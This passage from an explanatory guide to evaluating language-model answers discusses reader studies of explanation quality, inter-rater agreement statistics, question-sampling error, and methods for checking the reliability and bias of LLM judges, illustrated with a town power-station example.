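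The second study asked readers about their own needs. The participants were adults whose highest education was elementary school, high school, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Each saw an explanation at a random level and answered up to two questions:

1. Does it introduce a concept that you didn't know? If not, the participant got an explanation from the next level up.
2. Does the new concept connect to something you already know? If not, the participant got one from the next level down.

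An explanation counted as informative if the answer to both questions was yes. The researchers also recorded whether the informative explanation was the one for the participant's own level of education.

GPT-4 did worst with the most educated readers. Physics graduates found its graduate-level explanations informative for only 19% of the questions. Averaged over all groups, the web texts were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's explanations in relative terms. For this study, the researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that participants in the first study had placed at the intended level, so an explanation can seem suited to graduates without being informative to them.

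The questions were probably part of the problem, since the researchers had removed specialised ones and a physicist may already know why the sky is blue. This doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4 and the web texts, which answered the same questions. The version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The two-question test is still useful, but it wouldn't suit every reader, because an executive might learn no new concept from an answer and still get the figure they need to decide whether to buy a generator.

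### Liking, understanding and deciding

Readers can like an answer without understanding it, and they can understand it without making a better decision. An evaluator can test the three separately with the executive of the cold-storage business:

| What to measure | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Liking | How useful was this answer, from 1 to 5? |
| Understanding | How often would the batteries run out, and how uncertain is that estimate? |
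| Decision | Would you buy a generator that costs £15,000 a year? What if it cost £150,000? |

Suppose a long power cut would spoil stock worth £400,000. If the batteries run out once in ten years, the expected loss is £40,000 a year. Across the full range of once in five to once in twenty years, the expected loss is between £20,000 and £80,000 a year. If spoiled stock is the only concern, the cheap generator is worth buying throughout that range and the expensive one never is. An executive who would buy both, or neither, hasn't used the answer well, even if they gave it a 5. Other executives should answer the same questions after reading a general answer, because some would choose correctly without tailoring.

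People can prefer the same explanations that help them make better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with the help of an AI's suggested answers. They answered 48.5% correctly with the suggestion alone, 55.5% with an expert's explanation, and 72.5% with a language model's explanation. They also rated the model's explanations most favourably.

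With the explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's right suggestions, up from 62.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%. The explanations therefore did more than make people more trusting, since trust alone would have led them to accept more of the wrong suggestions too. Wrong suggestions still led to wrong answers more than half the time.

A test of understanding can also agree with readers' ratings. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's summaries of court opinions were more likely to identify the court's decision than people who read legal experts' summaries, and they rated GPT-4's summaries clearer.

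In other cases, a high rating is misleading. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations meant to teach people a strategy. Model judges rated the language models' explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who worked the strategy out for themselves. Short explanations by experts did help learners who started out stronger. These results are tentative because they come from exploratory comparisons of subgroups, but the paper's explanation is plausible: the models' texts were longer and more complex, and the judges' criteria didn't penalise that.

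Readers may also take more from a sentence than its author intended. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople considered scientific conclusions more general and more credible than experts did. The executive might read "The batteries cover calm spells" as a guarantee, while the engineer would assume there were exceptions. A comprehension test should therefore include a question that exposes this mistake, such as whether the batteries could run out next winter.

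Giving these tests to a model playing the executive would be cheaper, but the model may know too much. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people to decide whether a text came from a person or an AI. A model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time when given explanations, while people performed close to chance. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise AI-generated text. Likewise, a model told to act as if it had no engineering training still knows what "shed load" means and could pass a comprehension test that most executives would fail.

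### Engineers, policymakers and executives

Most readers in these studies were laypeople, students or paid participants. Their education level is a poor substitute for profession, because a grid engineer and an executive may both have master's degrees but need different answers.

A reader's familiarity with the subject also affects how informative their rating is. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), readers who knew least about a topic found the simplest summaries much easier to read than the most complex ones, while readers who knew the topic well rated them about the same. An engineer may therefore give nearly the same clarity rating to a good technical answer and a version for residents. Asking the engineer to specify the backup capacity from each version would be more informative.

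Besides the ratings that five data scientists gave XstrAI's texts, the closest evidence about engineers concerns programming. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research on questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Language models' answers to these questions often contained errors, but users could still prefer them because they were well written.

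Sci2Pol-Bench has the most relevant texts for policymakers, but political scientists reviewed its materials, not policymakers. Its rubric describes what a policymaker needs reasonably well. However, neither the review nor the rubric is evidence that a minister or councillor would understand a high-scoring brief better, or vote differently after reading it.

None of these studies tested executives. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest. Three mortgage professionals, two with more than twenty years' experience, rated whether the reasons in a model's notes on loan applications were relevant to the risk, fitted the proposed decision and explained it well. Prospective borrowers separately rated explanations intended for them. The professionals' criteria are closer to their work than a general question about clarity, but three people can't represent an industry. A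 stronger test would have professionals approve or refuse past applications with and without the notes, and would check their decisions against which borrowers repaid.

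## How far human raters agree and how many questions are needed

Almost every measurement of breadth or audience fit relies on people to score answers or to check automated scores. If two careful people would score the same answer differently, a model's result depends partly on who rated it. The result also depends on which questions the evaluator chose.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read 100 answers and decide whether each one covers the environmental angle:

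| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A says yes** | 85 | 6 |
| **Rater A says no** | 6 | 3 |

They agree on 88 answers out of 100. But each rater says yes 91 times, so they would agree often even if neither had read the answers. Two people handing out yeses and noes at random in these proportions would both say yes 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the time and both say no 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 83.6%, and Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

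*kappa* = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) = 0.27

Agreement was weak on the "no" ratings. At least one rater said no to 15 answers, but both said no to only three of them, so an evaluator looking for answers that ignore the environment would get very different lists from the two raters.

Kappa also depends on how the answers split between yes and no. If the raters had agreed on 44 yeses and 44 noes, with the same 12 disagreements, the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

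Cohen's kappa compares two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

*alpha* = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is also 0.27. On a five-point scale, an evaluator can square the distance between two ratings, so that 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. The choice of distance matters when raters often give neighbouring scores. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. A version of kappa for several raters was lower than alpha because it treated neighbouring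 scores as complete disagreement.

Alpha can be very low even when raters almost agree. Two annotators in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Their scores were within one point 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.043. Nearly all the scores fell in a narrow range, so even small differences were as large as those expected by chance. The raw agreement and the typical distance between ratings are therefore worth publishing along with alpha.

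Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that raters of long research answers agreed more when the systems were very different from one another. Raters who can easily tell a good system from a bad one may still disagree about which of the two best is better.

### Agreement on coverage, diversity and audience fit

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an AI interviewer and tested how well its notes covered each topic. Three people compared 100 sets of notes with lists of facts and scored each set of notes from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.65. All three gave the same score 39% of the time, compared with 4% if they had chosen scores at random, and all three were within one point 82% of the time. The researchers had balanced the sample so that a model judge gave each of the five scores equally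 often. Alpha would probably have been lower in a sample where most notes were nearly complete.

A second study of interviews found almost the same level of agreement. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), two people used three categories to rate how fully five interviews covered a survey. They agreed 76% of the time, with an alpha of 0.64.

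In both studies, the raters knew what the text was supposed to cover. People do much worse without a list, as Nie and colleagues found when they asked readers to count the opinions in a paragraph. Raters would probably agree much more on which viewpoints an answer about the power station covers if they had the six viewpoints in front of them.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) calculate how varied a set of stories is from labels for each story's genre, tone and style. They had people label 100 short stories this way. The raters chose the same label 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.7% for quality checks such as whether the story was complete. The researchers suggest that a story's genre, tone and style can each have several reasonable readings.

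These are raw percentages, and correcting for chance could reverse the order. If raters used the nine genres equally often, chance agreement would be 11%, and the 80.6% agreement on genre would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. The quality checks were yes-or-no questions that most stories probably passed. If each rater passed 98% of stories for coherence, chance agreement would be 96.1%, and the 97% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.23. Raters gave matching labels less often for diversity than for quality, but that doesn't establish that they judged diversity less reliably.

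Agreement on audience fit varies across studies. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), raters scored personalised meeting summaries on seven criteria. Fit to the reader's level of knowledge had the lowest alpha, 0.68, and factual accuracy had the highest, 0.84. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists agreement figures from many earlier studies. In one of them, seven people rated how readable passages were, and the median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.50.

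Raters can also disagree about scores but agree about which system is better. Anugraha and colleagues asked five experts in qualitative or human-centred research to rate 20 interviews by SparkMe and a rival system. Alpha was only 0.12 for whether the follow-up questions built on what the interviewee had said, yet all five experts gave SparkMe the higher average. They apparently had different ideas of what deserved a 4 but noticed the same difference between the systems. If each rater scores every system, as in the crossed design for audiences, one rater's strictness doesn't favour either system.

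### Vague criteria

Raters may disagree because they are answering different questions. Asked whether an answer "covers the environmental angle", one might accept "There would be environmental effects" while the other expects a specific effect. A definition with examples would settle this:

> The rating is yes if the answer names at least one specific effect on the environment. "Wind would cut the town's emissions" counts, but "There would be environmental effects" does not. Lost income for fishing crews counts as economic, but harm to fish counts as environmental.

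A trial round is the best source of examples. If most of the 12 disagreements in the first table concern fishing, the evaluator knows which sentence to add.

Fuller guidelines seem to have improved agreement between raters scoring summaries of product reviews in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025). Overall alpha rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second. The paper attributes the improvement on relevance to detailed guidelines on what counts as important, though practice may have contributed. Coverage of the product's main aspects had some of the highest agreement in both rounds, because raters could check the summary against the reviews.

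In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists judged AI-written teaching material. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries but 0.05 for multiple-choice questions. Both were qualified for both tasks, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the low agreement on the questions. The paper suggests that the criteria for judging the questions needed more detail, although a narrow range of scores could also have lowered alpha.

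Definitions should also say what to ignore. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos asked people to rate the diversity of sets of stories from three models. Their model beat one rival by 31% in these ratings but by only 10.5% on the automated diversity score. The rival's stories were poorly written, and the researchers suspect that this made people reluctant to call them diverse. An instruction such as "Rate how much the stories differ, even if they are badly written" might have reduced this effect.

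### Careless rating

Tired or hurried raters make errors that better definitions won't prevent. It helps to train raters by having them score practice answers, compare their scores with the agreed ones and discuss any differences. The evaluator can later repeat a few answers to check whether each rater is still consistent.

Logs can reveal carelessness, but they need interpretation. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), a study of errors by image models, recorded each rater's speed, confidence and accuracy on 20 practice items. One rater worked quickly and chose "medium confidence" every time. Another had a logged median time of 0.2 seconds per item because a later review had saved every answer again and overwritten the original times. Two authors who served as raters matched the reference answers on only 50% and 55% of the practice items, which suggests that the task was difficult or the reference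 answers were debatable.

The study kept all five raters. An evaluator who wants to exclude raters should set the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily drop whoever disagreed with the expected outcome.

### Different expertise

An engineer would immediately see that "Size the BESS for a 1-in-20-year wind lull" addresses the risk of a power cut, but a rater without engineering training might not. The remedy is to select raters who can understand the material. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* includes a study of the credibility of news articles in which alpha was 0.44 to 0.48 for crowd workers and 0.75 to 0.83 for experts.

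Agreement can depend more on the choice of raters than on the choice of texts. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because of who the annotators were.

Coverage needs to be rated by people who understand the subject, and audience fit by people who belong to the audience. High agreement is not a reason to choose particular raters. Three engineers might agree perfectly that a technical answer is clear, but their agreement doesn't show that an executive would find it clear.

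### Real differences of opinion

Careful, qualified people with clear instructions still disagree on some questions. One resident considers "wait until batteries get cheaper" a separate viewpoint, while another considers it a polite way to oppose the wind farm. One councillor wants a single page, while another wouldn't trust such a short answer on such a large decision.

Averaging works for careless errors because they tend to cancel out, which brings the average closer to the right score. When people have different needs or standards, there may be no single right score for the average to approach. Take these invented ratings of audience fit:

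| | Engineers | Residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The averages are equal, but Answer A is excellent for engineers and useless to residents, while Answer B is mediocre for both. The average also depends on the mix of raters. With nine engineers and one resident, Answer A would average 4.6.

Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example for models that predict people's opinions. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group but still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

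The remedy is to report results by group. If raters disagree over what counts as a viewpoint, for example, a report could give coverage under both definitions and the number of raters who favoured each. Such disagreements may be common. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items in three benchmarks by how far human raters agreed. On every criterion, more than a third of the items had only partial or low consensus.

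An evaluator can test whether a rater's unusual scores reflect a stable outlook. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this with ratings of emotional situations by comparing how each person departed from the consensus in one half of the situations with how they departed from it in the other half. The correlation was 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Random carelessness would not produce such a consistent pattern, but a misunderstood instruction could, so it's still worth asking raters to explain their scores.

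### Error from the choice of questions

Even with perfect raters, a coverage score would change if the evaluator had asked different questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. The standard error measures how much the average score would typically vary from one sample to another. Suppose a model's coverage has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 60 questions:

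*standard error* = 0.25 ÷ √60 = 0.032

*95% interval* = average score ± 1.96 × 0.032 = average score ± 0.06

A model with an average of 0.40 could therefore plausibly have a true average from 0.34 to 0.46, a range that would include all eight models' scores on OvertonBench. The 0.25 is an assumption, so an evaluator should calculate the real figure from the scores on each question. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, or 240 here.

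The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If an evaluator asks each of the 60 questions on behalf of an engineer, a policymaker and an executive, using all 180 answers in the formula would shrink the interval from 0.06 to 0.04 either way. But if a question that is hard for one audience is equally hard for the others, three answers to it reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions no more than one would, and the interval should stay at 0.06. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

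This calculation leaves out error from other choices. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If that applied here, the interval would extend between 0.11 and 0.16 in either direction. Adding questions also can't correct a reference list that omits the fishing fleet.

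### Comparing two models on the same questions

Some questions are harder to cover than others, and they tend to be harder for every model. In this invented example, the scores vary much more than the differences between them:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the town replace its power station? | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Should the school day start later? | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
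| Should the harbour ban cars? | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

If each model had answered different questions, Model B might have come out ahead simply by getting easier ones. When both answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract the scores question by question, which removes the difficulty they share. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores:

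*SE of difference* = √(*SE*ₐ² + *SE*ᵦ² − 2*r* × *SE*ₐ × *SE*ᵦ)

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the formula is:

*questions* = 7.85 × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

With a standard deviation of 0.25 for both models, the results are:

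| Correlation between the models' scores | 95% interval for the difference with 60 questions | Questions needed to detect 0.05 | Questions needed to detect 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.09 | 393 | 1,091 |
| 0.5 | ±0.06 | 197 | 546 |
| 0.8 | ±0.04 | 79 | 219 |

Using the same questions for both models helps only if their scores rise and fall together. If one model is better on politics and the other on family life, the correlation may be low or negative, and the interval won't narrow. Even with a correlation of 0.8, 60 questions are too few to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably.

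### Repeated answers and more raters

A model's score on a question also varies because the model can write a different answer each time. Averaging the scores of several answers reduces this variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, when both models answered the same questions, this variation was larger on most tests than the variation from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Coverage scores may behave differently from tests with right answers, so an evaluator should measure both sources of variation in a pilot.

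Lowering the temperature until the model always gives the same answer is not a good substitute. Miller warns that this can change the average score and make scores vary more from question to question.

The number of raters needed depends on how much they disagree and what the evaluator wants to measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used data in which 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. It simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its ratings changed at random. Telling the models apart took 5,000 ratings (40 per conversation) when comparing majority verdicts, but 1,000 (100 per conversation) when comparing the full spread of ratings. The usual three to five raters may therefore be too few when the evaluator also wants to measure disagreement.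 But on a set of social media comments, one rating per comment was enough for several measures based on majority verdicts.

Evaluators should also keep track of who gave each rating, because ratings from the same person are not independent. People had rated the social media comments in batches of 20, so one strict rater affected all 20 ratings in a batch. Pandita and colleagues found that 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the models apart by majority verdicts when they ignored this batching, but the figure rose to 2,500 when they accounted for it.

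As Wang points out, the choice of questions adds no error when the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. A council that only wants advice on its power station would learn more by putting its question to each model 20 times and having engineers, skippers and other residents rate the answers than by looking up an average over 60 questions about other subjects.

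## Checking a language model used as the judge

An evaluator can check a model judge in five steps, starting with the easiest: score the same answer several times, score it again after rewording and reordering it without changing its content, replace the judge with another model, compare the judge's scores with people's on each criterion, and plant faults in answers to see whether the judge detects them. If the judge fails an early check, the later ones may not be worth doing, but passing the early checks is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

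### Repeating the same input

A language model used as a judge can give the same text different scores on different runs. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on tasks from the German public sector, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Scores from its judge, GPT-4o Mini, varied between runs even with the temperature set to zero and a fixed random seed. The judge scored 200 items per task ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the criterion. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

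A judge can be consistent without any skill, for example by giving every answer a 4. Consistency can also be misleading, as in the next study, where one judge gave identical scores every time it read the same text but changed its score by up to two points out of ten when the same content was reordered.

### Changing the wording and order

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. Like an answer about the power station, each plan had to serve several parties at once. The researchers adapted each of five real requests to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers. They then prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for each version, for 60 seed answers in total.

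They then produced 55 variants of each plan, using 11 kinds of change with five versions of each. Some variants discussed the travellers in a different order or moved the passage about whoever got the worst deal. Others reversed the explanation of a compromise, paraphrased the text or turned prose into a table. A language model did the harder rewriting from a record of the plan's facts, so that it would not add or drop anything. Three judges scored every variant from 1 to 10, and also scored each unchanged plan five times. These are the results for the good and middling plans:

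| Travellers | Variance when the judge reread the same plan | Variance across the variants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 2.6 |

With eight travellers, changing the presentation produced 2.64 times as much variance in the scores as repeating the judging unchanged. The typical spread, which is the square root of the variance, was about 1.05 points instead of 0.65, or 1.6 times as large. Variance across presentations nearly doubled between two travellers and eight, but the ratio did not rise steadily, because the judges were also less consistent when they reread the plans for larger groups. Scores for the poor plans did not become less stable as groups grew, probably because those scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

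The three judges behaved differently. Gemini 3 Flash never changed its score on a reread, so all of its variance came from presentation. When DeepSeek V4 Flash scored middling plans for eight travellers, changing the presentation produced hardly more variance than rereading did (1.32 compared with 1.31). Leaving Gemini out of the published figures for eight travellers reduces the ratio to roughly 1.5.

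One of the plans was for a weekend trip by a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person in a hurry to see the popular sights. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed the three travelers changed Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five different orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3, although some of that spread may be normal variation between repeated runs.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the instability to weights that the judge never states. A single score for a plan that serves several people depends on how much each person counts:

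*score* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *uᵢ* is how well the answer serves person *i*, *wᵢ* is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an answer about the power station deserves an 8 from residents, a 7 from businesses and a 3 from the fishing fleet. With equal weights it scores 6.0. If residents and businesses split the remaining weight equally, the score is 5.25 when the fleet's weight is a half and 6.6 when it is a fifth. The judge may give the fleet more weight if the answer discusses it first.

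When the researchers had Gemini state its weights, though, changes in those weights explained only 2–7% of the variance in its scores. Most of the instability must have come from elsewhere, such as the judge's estimates of how well the plan served each traveller. The researchers also assume that people would give all the variants the same score, which is more plausible for a change of bullet style than for a reversed explanation. Because the plans came from only five requests, the exact ratios may not apply to other kinds of text.

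*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that generates such variants automatically, including paraphrases, changes of layout, longer and shorter versions, and answers altered so that the correct verdict flips. In tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four. Judges did worst on student essays graded from 1 to 6, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of paraphrases. Its average error on the essays was about a third of a grade, so many of its misses were probably small. The 40% figure also comes from only ten paraphrases, too few to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 70%.

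### Replacing the judge

Dalerci and colleagues had three models from different companies judge the same 200 items for each criterion. The models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Of five combinations of criterion and task, only the factual correctness of answers to questions passed 0.67, a conventional minimum. Factual correctness reached only 0.55 for summaries, perhaps because they leave more room for interpretation than short answers do.

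Scores for the same item varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. The judges also ranked the items differently, so differences in strictness don't fully explain the variation. The researchers read the worst disagreements and found that GPT-4o Mini called an answer unfaithful to its source unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. The same difference would affect a coverage score for the power station. A strict judge might not match "Household bills would rise" with an answer saying that the town would have to borrow heavily and recover the money from electricity customers.

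The researchers advise reading their rankings as broad tiers instead of exact positions. On question answering, 16 of the 39 models were in the top tier because the uncertainty from the choice of test items was too large to separate them from the leader. Disagreement between judges adds to that uncertainty. These results concern agreement among models, mostly on factual criteria, so they don't show how well a judge would match people on breadth or audience fit.

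*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges of different sizes and generations and found that upgrading to a newer or larger one did not uniformly improve reliability. An evaluator who changes the judge should therefore repeat the checks. The old answers also need rescoring, because scores from two judges can't be combined in one ranking, as the altered version of OvertonBench's automated judge illustrates.

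High raw agreement between judges can also be no better than chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models answer six yes-or-no questions about AI responses, including whether a response was safe. On English responses to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, the judges gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

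For example, suppose five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls every response unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so raw agreement is 67%, although no judge has distinguished one response from another. Because five sixths of all verdicts are "safe", chance agreement is 72%. Raw agreement is below that, so alpha is negative, at about −0.2. The real judges' verdicts had a similar pattern, with Claude Haiku calling most of the advice unsafe and the others mostly calling it safe.

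Safety is a different kind of criterion from breadth or audience fit, so these figures don't show how well judges would agree on viewpoints. But the statistical problem is the same as with the two raters of the environmental angle, who nearly always said yes. The six judges agreed much better on whether a model had refused a request about violence or crime (95% agreement, alpha of 0.90), probably because refusals are easy to recognise.

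### Comparing the judge with people on each criterion

A judge's overall score can resemble people's even if its scores on individual criteria do not. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the sentences, and three people rated each sentence in a subset of 60.

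The judge and the people ranked the same two models lowest. But the judge's correctness scores correlated at only 0.21 with people's accuracy ratings, compared with 0.90 for their ratings of how coherent the sentence was. The judge may have been giving higher correctness scores for clear writing, though correlations across five models are very imprecise. Its own coherence score was no use for comparing answers, because 59 of the 60 got full marks.

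In the largest disagreements with people, the judge tended to favor explanations that stayed close to the excerpt. When a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model explained that she was astonished. People rated this explanation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. Another explanation stayed on the topic of the excerpt but made a weak inference, and the judge gave it a 5 while people gave it 2.22. The researchers recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest. Even the evidence that a judge can eliminate weak models is limited, because one of the two weakest often stopped in mid-sentence, an easy fault to spot.

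For the power station, an evaluator could have people score a sample of answers for coverage, validity and audience fit, then calculate how well the judge agrees with them on each criterion. The evaluator should also report how well the people agree with one another, since a judge is unlikely to match raters who disagree. The report should state which measure of agreement was used. The 81% match with human annotators in *S³-Bench* is raw agreement, so it isn't comparable with an alpha of 0.81.

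A judge of audience fit needs to be compared with each audience separately, because its scores can match the average rating across groups without matching any one group's ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares judges with the full spread of each group's ratings, and tests whether telling a judge to answer as a member of a group moves its ratings closer to that group's or further away. The same test would show whether telling a judge "You run a cold-storage business" makes its scores more like those of real executives.

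### Planting faults

If the evaluator damages an answer deliberately, the correct change in its score is known in advance. Suppose an answer for the executive covers all six viewpoints on the town's list and nothing else:

| Change | What should happen to the scores |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence about calm spells | Coverage falls from 6/6 to 5/6 |
| Repeat three sentences in other words | Coverage and validity stay the same |
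| Add two baseless objections | Validity falls from 6/6 to 6/8 |
| Tell the judge that the reader is an engineer | Audience fit falls, coverage stays the same |
| Change nothing | Every score stays the same |

*BabelJudge* (2026) gives automatic recipes for several such faults, including cutting off the end of an answer, altering its numbers, removing names and repeating sentences. Repetition is particularly informative because it makes the answer both longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

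Deletions are often harder to detect than additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which models reviewed answer keys with planted defects and caught inserted items six to seven times more often than omitted ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can only check for things it can name, so confirming that nothing is missing requires a list of everything that should be there. The paper also cites a mental health study that suggests the opposite, but that study used a different task and measure.

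Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same weakness when they read one judge's explanations. The judge often failed to flag responses that gave a flat verdict, such as a predicted credit score, without warning that it might be wrong, even though the prompt included a question about warnings. In one case, it rated the English version of a response safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although neither version had one.

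Judges can also miss poor adaptation to a reader. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), models judged whether answers made suitable use of information about the user. Two people each recognised 94.4% of the 36 answers that made too little use of it, while the best reported judge recognised 63.9%. The gap is large, although the sample is small. A test of a judge also needs answers without errors, because a judge that labelled every answer in this benchmark as using too much personal information would score 67.7% for recognising errors while rejecting every good answer.

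### Judges that take sides

On contested questions, a judge may give higher scores to answers it agrees with. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political disputes, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste. Each had two possible positions. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, handled these questions in different roles.

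The models could answer by agreeing, disagreeing or calling the matter debatable. When acting as judges, they read an argument of up to 100 words for each position, written by another copy of the same model. They then either compared the two arguments, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a tie or two equal scores as neutral. They varied the order of the arguments because models often favour an argument for coming first or second.

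The models were fairly neutral when answering but took sides much more often when judging, especially when they compared the two arguments directly. They also took sides after reading a debate between two models, and each judge's neutrality changed little whichever models debated. On political questions, the judges tended to rely on constitutional precedent. They also took firm positions on matters of taste, for example that watching sport on television is better because it is convenient.

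Part of the contrast comes from how the study measured neutrality. Picking "debatable" from three options is easier than giving two different texts exactly the same score, and one argument may have been better written than the other. GPT-4o also tended to take a side when answering if the prompt didn't offer a neutral option. Scoring the arguments separately sometimes produced more neutral results than answering did, notably on questions about ambiguous language. Still, a model's balanced answers are not evidence that it will be a balanced judge.

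An evaluator can use mirrored answers to test whether the judge favours one side. One answer gives the three viewpoints for the wind farm and the other gives the three against, in equally clear sentences of similar length. Both cover half of the town's list, so both should score 0.50. If the answer for the wind farm consistently scores higher, the judge is favouring that side. Asking the judge whether each viewpoint appears in an answer leaves less room for this bias than asking which answer is better.

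### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores cancels out errors that differ from judge to judge, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. The usual formula for this is:

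*effective judges* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of about 0.2, ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. If new judges had the same correlation, a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. Choosing judges from different model families or varying the prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

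Running one judge many times is even more limited. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the average settles on the judge's typical weights, which may not be the ones the evaluator wanted. If a judge usually undervalues the fishing fleet, the average of a hundred runs will undervalue it too.

### Narrower questions and calibration

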